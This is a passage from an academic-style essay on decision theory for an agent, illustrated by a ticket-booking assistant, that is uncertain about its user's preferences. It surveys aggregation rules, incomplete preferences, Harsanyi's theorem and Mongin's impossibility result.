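The assistant books the train. If the coach sells out, the plane's total is 0.6 and the train's is 0.4, so the assistant books the plane. No single ranking fits both choices, because the train would have to be both above and below the plane.

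The assistant would never book the coach, which is below the train in both rankings. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) criticises the Borda rule for this sensitivity to inferior options. Under majority voting, the assistant would have booked the plane both times, because the ranking that puts it first has 60% of the credence. So the Borda rule can make an agent incoherent in a case where majority voting doesn't. It also doesn't remove the Condorcet cycle. The three tickets tie when all are on sale, but when only two are on sale the Borda rule is the same as majority voting, so the choices between pairs still form a cycle.

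The assistant can fix this by always scoring the tickets against a list of all three, even when some are not on sale. The train then always beats the plane, and the totals of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 serve as a utility function. The calculation is the same as turning each plausible ranking into the utilities 2, 1 and 0, then averaging over the resulting utility functions. The assistant gets action coherence by assuming that every step in a ranking is the same size, although nothing its user said supports that.

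MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to score only the available options, because they think an agent could hardly work out how an option compares with every conceivable alternative. A program that sells three kinds of ticket could easily make these comparisons, so this objection has less force for the booking assistant than for someone making a moral decision.

#### The case for the Borda rule

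MacAskill and colleagues' main argument for the rule is that it uses everything in a ranking. They imagine Julia, a judge who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. Her credences are:

- 35% in convict > retrial > acquit;
- 34% in retrial > acquit > convict; and
- 31% in acquit > retrial > convict.

If she follows the view she finds most credible, she will convict. But she thinks a retrial is almost as likely to be best as convicting, and she is certain that it is at least second best. The Borda rule recommends the retrial, with a total of 1.34, against 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting.

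Majority voting also favours the retrial. Many voting methods choose the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and use a further rule when majorities form a cycle. One such method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. MacAskill and colleagues reject all of these methods because they can respond perversely to evidence. In their example, Jane, a military commander, has four plans and five moral theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4 and her credences in the others shrink in proportion, the smallest-worst-defeat method switches from plan D to plan B, even though that theory ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved that every method of this kind can go wrong in this way. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves Jane from plan A to plan D, which the theory ranks higher.

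Among the plausible voting methods commonly discussed, only those that give each position a score avoid this problem. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if the agent thinks each option in every pair is equally likely to be the better one. Someone with 50% credence in plane > train > coach and 50% in coach > train > plane might object that the train is the safe choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favoring the train for this reason is a form of risk aversion, and that an agent who is neutral about risk when averaging utilities should be neutral here too.

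They accept that their preferred version can change its choice when a losing option is removed, and say they aren't sure how serious this is. One standard worry is that a trader could exploit such an agent, but they cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that even agents with circular preferences can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson replies that a little reasoning backwards from the last trade defeats Ahmed's defence. In elections, voters could also misreport their rankings to change the result, but that isn't a problem here because an agent already knows the rankings it is combining.

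#### Objections and alternatives

The Borda rule's recommendation also depends on how the agent counts its options. MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which someone can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch, push a man in front of it or do nothing. With certain credences, the rule recommends flicking the switch. If the switch can go left or right with the same result, flicking it counts as two options, and the rule recommends doing nothing. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its size and the scores stay the same. Nehring instead weights each comparison differently depending on the rankings.

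In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney doubts that anyone can define these sizes in a principled way without absurd results. He also questions the equal steps, which add information that a bare ranking doesn't contain, but he doesn't rely much on this objection because one can always find some argument for equal steps. His stronger objection is that the rule is sensitive to irrelevant options. He thinks this sensitivity makes sense only if the scores stand in for hidden strengths of preference. If the user ranks ten other tickets between the plane and the coach, that might suggest she cares a lot about the difference. The assistant's user probably does have hidden strengths of preference, but the number of tickets in between depends partly on what the travel companies happen to sell.

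Another method from voting theory, the uncovered set, uses only pairwise majorities. Option A covers option B if A has a majority over B and over every option that B has a majority over. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. In the 60/40 example, the plane covers both other tickets, so the assistant books the plane whether or not the coach is on sale. In the Condorcet cycle, no ticket covers another, so the assistant may book any of the three. But when only two of them are on sale at a time, its choices still go in a circle.

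Tarsney focuses mainly on agents that know strengths of preference for some theories but not others, and tentatively recommends a two-stage method. The agent first combines theories that provide the same kind of information, using the best rule for that kind. It then combines the results with the remaining theories, using a rule that needs only the information they all provide. In his example, Betty can save five people by destroying a runaway truck, but doing so would kill its innocent driver and destroy the artworks inside. She has a credence of 0.3 in each of two theories that share a scale. The first assigns −30 to destroying the truck and −100 to doing nothing. The second, which includes the value of art, assigns −230 and −100. Two other theories only permit one act and forbid the other. She has a credence of 0.25 in the one that permits destroying the truck and 0.15 in the one that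 permits doing nothing.

Counting each theory separately favours destroying the truck by 0.55 to 0.45. But averaging the two theories that share a scale favours doing nothing, because the loss of the art matters so much under one of them. Their combined credence of 0.6 then counts towards doing nothing, which wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Tarsney admits that the result can depend on how the agent groups the theories. A booking assistant with only rankings would gain nothing from this approach, because it would have no strengths of preference to average in the first stage.

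### Following the most credible ranking

An agent can avoid combining rankings by acting on the one in which it has the most credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. As long as the assistant's credences stay the same, its choices among guaranteed tickets all fit one ranking, whichever tickets are on sale.

Julia's case shows one disadvantage of the rule. Another is that its choice depends on how finely the agent divides its rankings. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.35 in coach > train > plane, 0.33 in plane > train > coach and 0.32 in plane > coach > train. Under the rule, the assistant books the coach, despite its credence of 0.65 that the plane is her favourite.

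Gustafsson had defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, but his 2022 paper argues that it goes wrong when the agent expects to learn something. His argument can be adapted to the three tickets. Suppose there are two plausible utility functions, each with a credence of one half:

| Utility function | Plane | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Before the booking, the user will send a message that raises the assistant's credence in either u1 or u2 to 0.6. The assistant doesn't know yet which one. If it follows the more credible ranking, it will book the plane when the message supports u1 and the coach when it supports u2. If u1 is right, the message will support u1 with probability 0.6, so this plan has an expected utility of 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4. By symmetry, the plan has the same expected utility if u2 is right. Booking the train regardless of the message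 has an expected utility of 4 in both cases.

The plan is therefore worse under every utility function the assistant considers possible. This conclusion doesn't require a common scale, because each comparison uses only one function. Majority voting leads to the same plan, since the favoured ranking has more than half of the credence. So does the Borda rule, which gives the plane a total of 1.2, the train 1 and the coach 0.8 after a message in favour of u1.

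An observer could still find a utility function that fits these bookings. If the train had a utility of 2 instead of 4 under both functions, the best plan would be to book the plane or the coach according to the message. The assistant's choices would be coherent, but with a utility function that understates how much she likes the train.

Tarsney gives another example, with three choices and no learning. In terms of tickets, there are three equally credible utility functions and three trips, each with two tickets on sale. On each trip, one ticket is better by 1 under two of the functions, and the other is better by 10 under the third, which is a different function each time. A rule that uses only rankings will always pick the ticket that two functions rank higher. If utilities add up across trips, these choices total 2 under each function, whereas the opposite choices would total 10.

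#### Replies

Both examples assume that the plausible utility functions include strengths of preference, which the rules don't use. If the rankings really have no strengths, plans have no expected utilities to compare, so no plan can be worse in that sense. But if the strengths exist and the assistant doesn't know them, it can't tell whether it is choosing a plan with lower expected utility. For example, always booking the train would be the worse plan if the train's utility were 3 under both functions.

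MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only for theories without strengths, so neither example counts directly against that use of it. For theories with strengths but no common scale, they rescale the values to have equal variance. Gustafsson shows that this fails too. In his original case, the evidence also determines which two options are available. The assistant would choose between the plane and the train after a message for u1, and between the coach and the train after a message for u2. With only two options, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size in both functions, so the assistant again follows the more credible one and ends up with 3.4 instead of 4. Gustafsson concedes that it is odd for the options to depend on the evidence, and constructs a longer case in which a separate random event determines them.

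Another reply is that the agent should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. When all three tickets are on sale, the best plan under u1 is to book the plane whatever the message says, and the best plan under u2 is to book the coach whatever it says. Following the message is not the best plan under either function, so an assistant that chose its plan this way would avoid it. Gustafsson objects that an agent that sticks to its plan ignores new evidence about what matters. He also sees no reason why the time when the agent made its plan should have special authority later.

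The agent could instead keep responding to evidence but compare each option with everything that was possible at the start. This avoids the inferior plan in Gustafsson's case, but it makes the current choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson argues that any rule without comparisons between theories faces the same dilemma. When only two options remain and two theories rank them differently, an agent using such a rule can rely only on its credences, so it will follow the more credible theory. Doing so after each possible piece of evidence produces the inferior plan.

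Averaging on a common scale avoids both problems, provided that the agent always converts one theory's units into another's at the same rate. Gustafsson thinks any such rate is probably arbitrary, but suggests that averaging might still be the best approach available. If it isn't, he says, it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory. The booking assistant can't respond by settling on one view, because its uncertainty is about a particular person and it has good reason to be unsure.

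## What can an agent do when it acts only on what its plausible rankings agree on?

An agent with no good way to convert one utility function's units into another's can limit itself to preferences that don't need a conversion. Under the agreement rule, it prefers one option to another when every plausible utility function gives that option the higher expected utility:

f ≻ g if and only if EU_i(f) > EU_i(g) for every plausible u_i

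If every function gives the two options the same expected utility, the agent is indifferent. In all other cases, the rule leaves the pair undecided.

Suppose the booking assistant has some credence in each of these functions:

| Utility function | Plane | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Both functions also give an extra 0.1 to any ticket that comes with free coffee, so the assistant prefers a coach ticket with coffee to one without. But it has no preference between any two plain tickets, because u1 and u2 rank them in opposite orders. Tripling u2 doesn't change this, because it triples both sides of every comparison under u2.

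These preferences are transitive, because if f beats g and g beats h under every function, then f beats h under every function. They also satisfy independence, because giving two options the same chance of a third outcome shrinks the gap between them under each function without reversing it. The only von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom the rule clearly violates is completeness.

The rule ignores credences. An assistant that is 99% sure of u1 still has no preference between the plane and the coach, because u2 disagrees. It could drop every function in which its credence is below, for example, 5% and look for agreement among the rest. Its preferences would then stay transitive however many options there were, which isn't true if an agent applies a threshold to each comparison separately. But, as with My Favourite Theory, the result would depend on how finely the assistant divided its credence among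 the functions.

### The multi-utility theorem

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents that can't compare every pair of options. Aumann considered completeness the most questionable axiom, both as a standard of rationality and as a description of people. He looked for a single utility function that gives one option a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers it. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) explains that maximising such a function always leads to an option the agent could reasonably choose, but that the function doesn't show which comparisons the agent can't make. For example, u1 on its own ranks the plane above the coach, although the assistant doesn't.

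A set of functions does show this. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that an agent's weak preferences over lotteries are transitive, independent and continuous if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here p ≿ q means the agent considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q, and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. Continuity means that if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the lotteries pₙ and qₙ converge to p and q, then p ≿ q. Adding completeness reduces U to one function, up to scale and zero point, which gives the original theorem.

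Dubra and colleagues' proof covers any finite list of outcomes and some infinite ones. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, the theorem holds if the full list of outcomes is countable but can fail if it is uncountable.

The theorem uses a slightly weaker condition for strict preference than the agreement rule above, requiring one option to be at least as good as the other under every function and better under at least one. If only u2 gave any value to coffee, the assistant would prefer the coach with coffee under this condition but not under the stricter one. Evren proves a similar theorem for the stricter condition and acknowledges that its failure to rank the options in such cases is a disadvantage. But every function in Evren's set respects all of the agent's strict preferences,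 so maximising any one of them never leads to an option that the agent likes less than another available one.

The set U is not unique. Adding the average of u1 and u2 to the set, or tripling u2, leaves the assistant's preferences unchanged. So even someone who knew all of those preferences couldn't work out exactly which functions the assistant considers plausible, let alone its credence in each. Leonetti suggests reading U as the tastes a person thinks they might have in future, but the theorem also holds for someone who is sure of their tastes and has no view on some comparisons.

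### Preferential gaps

The assistant has no preference between the plane and the coach, but it isn't indifferent between them. If it were, adding free coffee to the coach ticket would make it prefer the coach. But u1 assigns 10 to the plane and only 0.1 to the coach with coffee, so the assistant still has no preference. A pair of options like this is called a preferential gap, meaning that neither option is preferred and a small improvement to one doesn't make it preferred. An improvement to the coach would close the gap only if it were worth more than 10 under u1.

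Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give an everyday example and a tragic one. Someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. They prefer the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one, but the extra ten cents doesn't settle whether to go bowling. Someone else can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, and the government offers free grief counselling only to the relatives of flood victims. Saving the father would therefore come with counselling, which makes it slightly better than before but not better than saving the mother.

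Bales and colleagues think that people with these attitudes can be fully rational. They add that completeness requires preferences over infinitely many outcomes, and that keeping those preferences coherent may take more computation than any finite agent can do. This second argument is weaker for an agent that can calculate its preferences from a formula as it needs them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a similar proposal, in which a person knows the results of some comparisons intuitively and derives others by reasoning. Reasoning may not fill every gap, though, since the assistant can't calculate whether its user likes flying.

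### How much agreement is enough?

Suppose now that the user's remarks settle the order as plane > train > coach, leaving only the strengths open. Set the coach's utility at 0, and let a be the step from coach to train and b the step from train to plane, both positive. The expected utility of any lottery is then

EU = a·P(train or plane) + b·P(plane)

If one lottery's probability is at least as high as another's on both counts, and higher on at least one, it has the higher expected utility whatever a and b are. If its probability is lower on either count, a large enough utility step there gives the other lottery the higher expected utility. So agreement on the order of sure outcomes settles a choice between lotteries only when one first-order stochastically dominates the other. A lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a probability of getting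 that outcome or something better, and for at least one outcome a higher probability.

If fog puts the passengers on a coach, a flight with a 10% chance of fog dominates a flight with a 20% chance. The 10% flight doesn't dominate the train, because it is less likely to provide something at least as good as the train. The same is true of a flight with a one-in-a-million chance of fog. An assistant that knows only that its user prefers the plane to the train and the train to the coach can't rule out that the user finds the train almost as good as the plane and the coach unbearable.

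This definition of dominance needs repair if the ranking of sure outcomes also has gaps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) discusses a problem that can be illustrated with a hotel voucher and a meal voucher. Having both is better than having either one, and either one is better than nothing, but the two vouchers can't be compared with each other. One lottery offers a 70% chance of both vouchers and a 30% chance of nothing. Another offers equal chances of both, the hotel only and the meal only. The first lottery passes the test above, since it has a 70% chance of something at least as good as the hotel voucher, compared with 67% for the second, and the same is true for the meal voucher. Yet it has a 30% chance of an outcome worse than anything in the second lottery. The repaired definition divides the two lotteries into slices of equal probability and pairs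 them up. Each slice of the dominant lottery must be at least as good as its partner, and at least one must be better.

The assistant can settle more choices if its plausible utility functions agree to some extent on how strong its preferences are. Suppose every plausible function assigns 0 to the coach, 1 to the plane and between 0.6 and 0.8 to the train. The flight's expected utility is 1 minus the chance of fog, so the assistant prefers the plane if that chance is below 20% and the train if it is above 40%. It has no preference in between. Narrowing the train's range also narrows the range of forecasts that leave the assistant undecided.

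If the plausible functions agree on every pair of lotteries, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that they differ at most in scale and zero point. The assistant may still be uncertain about how much is at stake for its user, but no remaining uncertainty affects its choices, including which ticket to book.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose an agent wants to fill all of its gaps and maximise the expectation of one utility function v, without going against anything that its plausible functions agree on. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result that leaves it only one way to do this. Harsanyi was writing about how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members, but here the plausible functions take the members' place. If v gives f at least as much expected utility as g whenever every u_i does, and strictly more whenever every u_i gives strictly more, then

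v = Σ_i w_i·u_i + b

where b is a constant, none of the weights w_i is negative and at least one is positive. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns v into a weighted average without changing any choice.

The theorem is easiest to see from a function that breaks its condition. Using u1 and u2 from the table, suppose the assistant chose a function v that gives the plane and coach 5 each and the train 6. This v equals −0.5·u1 − 0.5·u2 + 10, and it can't be written with non-negative weights. An even chance of the plane or the coach has an expected utility of 5 under both u1 and u2, whereas the train has 4. Both functions therefore rank the lottery above the train, but v ranks the train higher.

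An agent that respects agreement and has action coherence must therefore choose as if it were averaging its plausible utility functions with fixed weights. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If they are to reflect the agent's credences, the agent again has to find a common scale for the utility functions. The agreement rule avoids this problem only by leaving some options uncompared.

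### Maximality and E-admissibility

An assistant with gaps in its preferences still has to book something. Under a rule called maximality, it may choose any available option unless it prefers another. It may book the train, because the plane is better than the train only under u1, and the coach only under u2.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one utility function the agent allows, including weighted averages of those functions. If the assistant gives u1 weight w and u2 weight 1 − w, the plane scores 10w, the coach 10(1 − w) and the train 4. Whatever w is, either the plane or the coach scores at least 5, so the train is never best and the rule forbids it.

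If the train's utility rises to 6 under both functions, an equal-weight average gives the train 6 and the plane and coach 5 each. The train is now best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is E-admissible.

*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, gives an example with the same structure as the original table, but with uncertain likelihoods instead of uncertain utilities. It also develops a more general theory in which the agent needn't allow averages. Excluding averages can make sense for likelihoods, because averaging two probability distributions can make events dependent even if they are independent under both. It seems less suitable for the assistant. If the assistant allowed only u1 and u2, it could never book the train when all three tickets were on sale, even if the train had a utility of 9 under both.

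A third rule chooses the option with the best worst case. Under this rule and the original utilities, the assistant books the train, whose lowest utility is 4, because the plane and coach could each have 0. But adding 100 to every utility in u2 changes the lowest values to 10 for the plane, 4 for the train and 0 for the coach, so the assistant would book the plane. The rule therefore needs a common zero point as well as a common unit, while averaging needs only a common unit. It also violates independence.

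Maximality only requires the assistant to compare options in pairs, but E-admissibility can't be reduced to such comparisons. If only the plane and the train are on sale, the assistant may book either, and the same is true of the train and the coach. When all three are on sale, it has to reject the train, even though it doesn't prefer either of the other tickets to it. De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability*, make sense of this by interpreting rejection as the judgment that at least one of the other options is strictly better, without having to know which. They show that choices satisfying their axioms can be represented by a set of strict preference orders. The agent rejects an option when every order ranks another available option above it.

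Seidenfeld and colleagues also use the axiom that adding options to a menu can't make a rejected option acceptable. The assistant violated this axiom when it followed the Borda rule, because it chose the plane when only the plane and train were on sale but chose the train when the coach was on sale too.

### Tossing a coin instead

A program can always choose at random. If the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between the plane and the coach, the expected utility is 5 under both functions, which is better than the train's 4, so the agreement rule ranks the toss above the train. Once the toss is an option, maximality also rules out the train. A biased coin has the same effect if the probability of the plane is between 0.4 and 0.6.

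Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind, which David Pearce proved in 1984. If an option isn't best under any probability distribution over the states, some random mixture of the others is strictly better in every state. Evren proves a similar result for sets of utility functions. If the agent can mix its options freely and follows the strict agreement rule, maximality permits exactly the options that maximise some weighted average.

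Lederman thinks it is odd to prefer the coin toss, because the user will end up travelling by plane or by coach, and the assistant prefers neither of these to the train. Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Every plausible theory for complete preferences satisfies this axiom, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps.

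The proof uses a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. She considers an even chance of gaining or losing 4 apples exactly as good as no change, and likewise for oranges. By independence, tossing a coin to decide which of these two gambles she gets is also as good as no change. This leaves four equally likely outcomes:

- gain 4 apples;
- lose 4 apples;
- gain 4 oranges; or
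- lose 4 oranges.

Suppose now that the outcome in which she loses apples also gives her 4 oranges, and the one in which she loses oranges also gives her 4 apples. The gamble is then better than no change. In two of its outcomes she gains 4 oranges, and in one of those she also loses 4 apples. This pair is therefore worth the same to her as gaining 4 oranges and losing 2 apples. The other pair is worth the same as gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges. By independence, she must prefer a coin toss between these two trades to no change, even though she doesn't prefer either trade by itself to no change.

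Lederman responds by restricting independence to lotteries whose outcomes the agent can all compare, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. But he hasn't found a simple formula for the preferences it describes. The usual justification for violating independence in cases like Allais's, that people value security, also doesn't apply to this theory's violations.

The objection has less force for the assistant than for the consumer. The consumer's own preferences have gaps, whereas the assistant's gaps come from not knowing which of two complete utility functions its user has. She prefers the coin toss to the train under both u1 and u2, so if the assistant booked the train because of Negative Dominance, it would go against a preference it is certain she has. However, the assistant does have to stick to the result of the toss. Once the toss has selected the plane, the assistant has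 no preference between the plane and the train, so it could swap without going against its preferences.

### Coherent completion

A coherent completion of an agent's preferences fills every gap while keeping all the existing preferences and satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The philosopher Caspar Hare has proposed prospectism, a rule that permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent completion. The coherent completions of the assistant's agreed preferences over lotteries are the weighted averages in Harsanyi's theorem, so prospectism permits the same tickets as E-admissibility.

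Such an agent is arguably rational because it has no mistake to correct. It could settle each open question without giving up any preference it already has. Agents with circular preferences, or with the pair of preferences in Allais's example, can't do this because no utility function fits the preferences they already have. The test therefore separates an agent that has no view on some comparisons from one whose views conflict. Passing it also means that each permitted choice is one that some expected-utility maximiser with all of the agent's preferences could have made.

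Bales and colleagues accept incomplete preferences but reject prospectism. They discuss a case of Hare's, retold here with tickets. A fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes gets the plane ticket and which gets the coach ticket, and the right-hand envelope also contains a dollar. Prospectism requires the assistant to take the right-hand envelope, because both envelopes have an even chance of each ticket and only that one has the dollar. Bales and colleagues think the assistant may take either. However the coin landed, the assistant has no preference between one ticket with a dollar and the other ticket without it. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any option whose outcome is no worse than the alternatives in every state.

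Hare argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand envelope and that there is no reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues reply that counting the contents item by item can mislead. In their example, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It then adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both. You want the suit with the casual voucher far more than any other outcome, and only the left-hand box can contain that pair. Yet counting item by item favors the right-hand box, because both boxes offer the same chances of the suit and of each voucher, and only the right-hand box has the dollar. The example undermines Hare's argument but not prospectism, which compares whole outcomes.

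Hare also compares the case to one with the same prospects but a single envelope, which the assistant can take with or without a dollar. Refusing the dollar would clearly be wrong. Bales and colleagues point out that this is true whatever the odds of each ticket, but the verdict about two envelopes depends on the odds. If the right-hand envelope has a one-in-six chance of containing the plane ticket, prospectism permits either envelope. A defender of prospectism can answer that the left-hand envelope is then much more likely to contain the plane ticket, which matters if u1 is right. And when the odds are even, the assistant's user would want the envelope with the dollar under either function, just as she would want the coin toss.

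A more serious difficulty for action coherence is that an agent can follow a different completion each time it chooses. Suppose the assistant books the coach over the plane on Monday. On Tuesday the coach comes with free coffee, and it books the plane. Both choices are permissible, since u2 supports the first and u1 the second. But no single utility function can rank the coach at least as high as the plane, the plane at least as high as the coach with coffee, and the coach with coffee above the coach without it, as the assistant prefers. Whether such switching leaves an agent open to exploitation is a separate question. The assistant can avoid switching by picking one completion and keeping it, but that means fixing the weights on u1 and u2, which the agreement rule was meant to make unnecessary.

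## Does it matter whether the uncertainty is about likelihoods or about preferences?

An agent that averages can be unsure about either likelihoods or preferences and still have action coherence. If it is unsure about both and the two are connected, its choices may not fit any single utility function.

Averaging over utility functions worked because every function came with the same likelihoods. Suppose instead that each hypothesis the agent considers is a pair, with its own likelihoods p_i and its own utility function u_i, all on a common scale. If c_i is the agent's credence in pair i, then the average expected utility of option f is

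Σ_i c_i·Σ_s p_i(s)·u_i(f(s)) = Σ_s v(s, f(s)), where v(s, x) = Σ_i c_i·p_i(s)·u_i(x)

If f delivers outcome x in state s, that outcome adds v(s, x) to the total. The agent fits the expected-utility formula if v factors into one likelihood times one utility, v(s, x) = p(s)·u(x). In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) calls such a function a probability/utility pair.

### When the average factors

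There are three simple cases in which v factors:

- If all the pairs share the same likelihoods, v(s, x) is p(s) times the average utility of x.
- If all the pairs share the same utility function, v(s, x) is the average likelihood of s times u(x).
- If the agent's uncertainty about likelihoods is independent of its uncertainty about utilities, v(s, x) is the average likelihood of s times the average utility of x.

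The new airport with no weather records illustrates the second case. If the booking assistant gives equal credence to a 5% and a 40% chance of fog, it can act as if the chance were 22.5%. With utilities of 1 for the plane, 0.75 for the train and 0 for the coach, the plane ticket has an expected utility of 0.775, so the assistant books the plane.

In general, v(s, x) equals the average likelihood of s times the average utility of x, plus the covariance between the likelihood of s and the utility of x across the pairs. The covariance is positive if pairs that assign s a higher likelihood also tend to assign x a higher utility. It is zero in all three cases above.

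### A case that doesn't factor

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, share an account with the assistant. A request for one ticket arrives, and the assistant thinks it is equally likely to have come from either of them. They live in different cities and have opposite tastes:

| Traveller | Likelihood of a clear morning | Plane | Coach | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

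As before, if there is fog, the plane's passengers go by coach instead. If Ana is travelling, the plane ticket has an expected utility of 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−1) = 0.8. If Ben is travelling, its expected utility is 0.1·(−1) + 0.9·1 = 0.8. The train's expected utility is 0 in both cases, so the assistant prefers the plane ticket.

But suppose the assistant could also book a flight that was certain to take off. The flight's average utility would be 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0, and a guaranteed coach would also average 0. The assistant is therefore indifferent among a guaranteed plane, a guaranteed coach and a guaranteed train, yet it strictly prefers a ticket that can only lead to the plane or the coach.

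No utility function that values each outcome the same in every state can fit these preferences. Because the agent is indifferent among the three guaranteed journeys, such a function would have to give them all the same utility. The plane ticket would then have that utility too, whatever the chance of fog.

The assistant isn't making a mistake, because the weather is evidence about who is travelling. A clear morning would raise its credence that the traveller is Ana from 0.5 to 0.9. The plane ticket usually provides a plane if the traveller is Ana and a coach if the traveller is Ben, so the traveller has a 90% chance of getting the journey they like.

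A connection between likelihoods and tastes doesn't always have this effect. If the assistant's credence in Ana were 0.95, she would still be the more likely traveller in fog, so the assistant would rather provide a plane in either weather. Its choices would then fit Ana's utility function, but with a likelihood of about 94% for a clear morning, which is higher than the likelihood at either airport.

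### Spurious unanimity

Now suppose Ana and Ben are travelling together from the same airport and disagree about the weather there. Ana thinks the chance of a clear morning is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.1. The assistant is booking for both and gives their preferences equal weight.

The numbers are the same as before, and both colleagues prefer the plane ticket to the train. But they can't both be right about the chance of a clear morning. If that chance is q, the ticket has an expected utility of 2q − 1 for Ana and 1 − 2q for Ben. Their utilities add up to 0 in either weather, the same as for the train, so one gains only what the other loses.

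*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) criticises the Pareto principle, the rule that a group should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin objects that the rule applies equally to people who share their reasons and to people who reach the same preference for different reasons, and he thinks a group has no good reason to preserve the second kind of agreement. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, credits him with coining the phrase "spurious unanimity" and gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites a similar example about a duel, in which disagreements over beliefs and over tastes cancel out.

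The formula for v is the same in both stories about Ana and Ben. When only one of them is travelling, one pair is correct, and the weather is evidence about which. When both are travelling, both utility functions matter whatever the weather. An agent therefore needs to know what its pairs represent before it relies on their agreement.

The same problem can arise with expert advice. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, all the experts value an option at 100 but have very different beliefs. The decision-maker takes their disagreement as a reason to doubt the valuation and chooses a safe option instead.

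### Mongin's impossibility theorem

In 1995 Mongin proved that this conflict is general. As *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) summarises the result, when people disagree about both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship satisfies both the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects and expected utility theory. A dictatorship here means that the group's preferences are those of one member. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) also credits a 1979 paper by Hylland and Zeckhauser with an impossibility result of this kind.

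The case of two pairs shows why. Set the train's utility to 0 in both. By the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that respects their agreement must use a weighted sum

v(s, x) = w_1·p_1(s)·u_1(x) + w_2·p_2(s)·u_2(x)

In a table of the values of p(s)·u(x), with a row for each outcome and a column for each state, every row is a multiple of the row of likelihoods. In a weighted sum of two such tables, the rows are still multiples of a single row only if the likelihoods are the same, one utility function is a multiple of the other, or one of the weights is 0. Outside the first two cases, the agent has to ignore one pair of likelihoods and utilities completely.

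A credence of 0.95 in Ana could produce coherent choices because Ben's utilities are Ana's multiplied by −1. If Ben valued the train at 0.5 instead of 0, no mixture of the two pairs would factor.

An agent that is uncertain about both likelihoods and tastes must therefore go against a preference that all its plausible pairs share, follow one pair and ignore the others, or give up action coherence. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* extends the impossibility result to a wider class of preferences, including ones that let the group use its members' beliefs more flexibly.

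### What it costs to restore a single utility function

A state-dependent utility, which gives the same outcome different values in different states, can fit the assistant's choices. For the request from Ana or Ben, suppose the likelihood of a clear morning is 0.5, and a plane journey is worth 0.8 on a clear morning and −0.8 in fog. The coach has the opposite values, and the train is worth 0 either way. These numbers reproduce every choice the assistant makes.

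The drawback is that an observer can no longer infer the agent's likelihoods from its choices. A likelihood of 0.8 for a clear morning fits those choices equally well if the plane is worth 0.5 when it is clear and −2 in fog, because 0.8·0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2·(−2) = −0.4, the same products as before. This makes it hard to check that the likelihoods change only with evidence.

Nau points out that the problem already exists in Savage's theory. Even if an agent's preferences satisfy the axiom of state independence, its true utilities could be scaled differently in each state, which would affect its choices exactly as a difference in likelihoods would. According to *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Mongin showed in 1998 that the impossibility persists even with state-dependent utilities, as long as preferences still identify a unique belief.

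Another solution is to describe the outcomes more finely. "Ana flies" and "Ben flies" become separate outcomes, worth 1 and −1, and each state specifies both the traveller and the weather:

| Traveller | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.45 |

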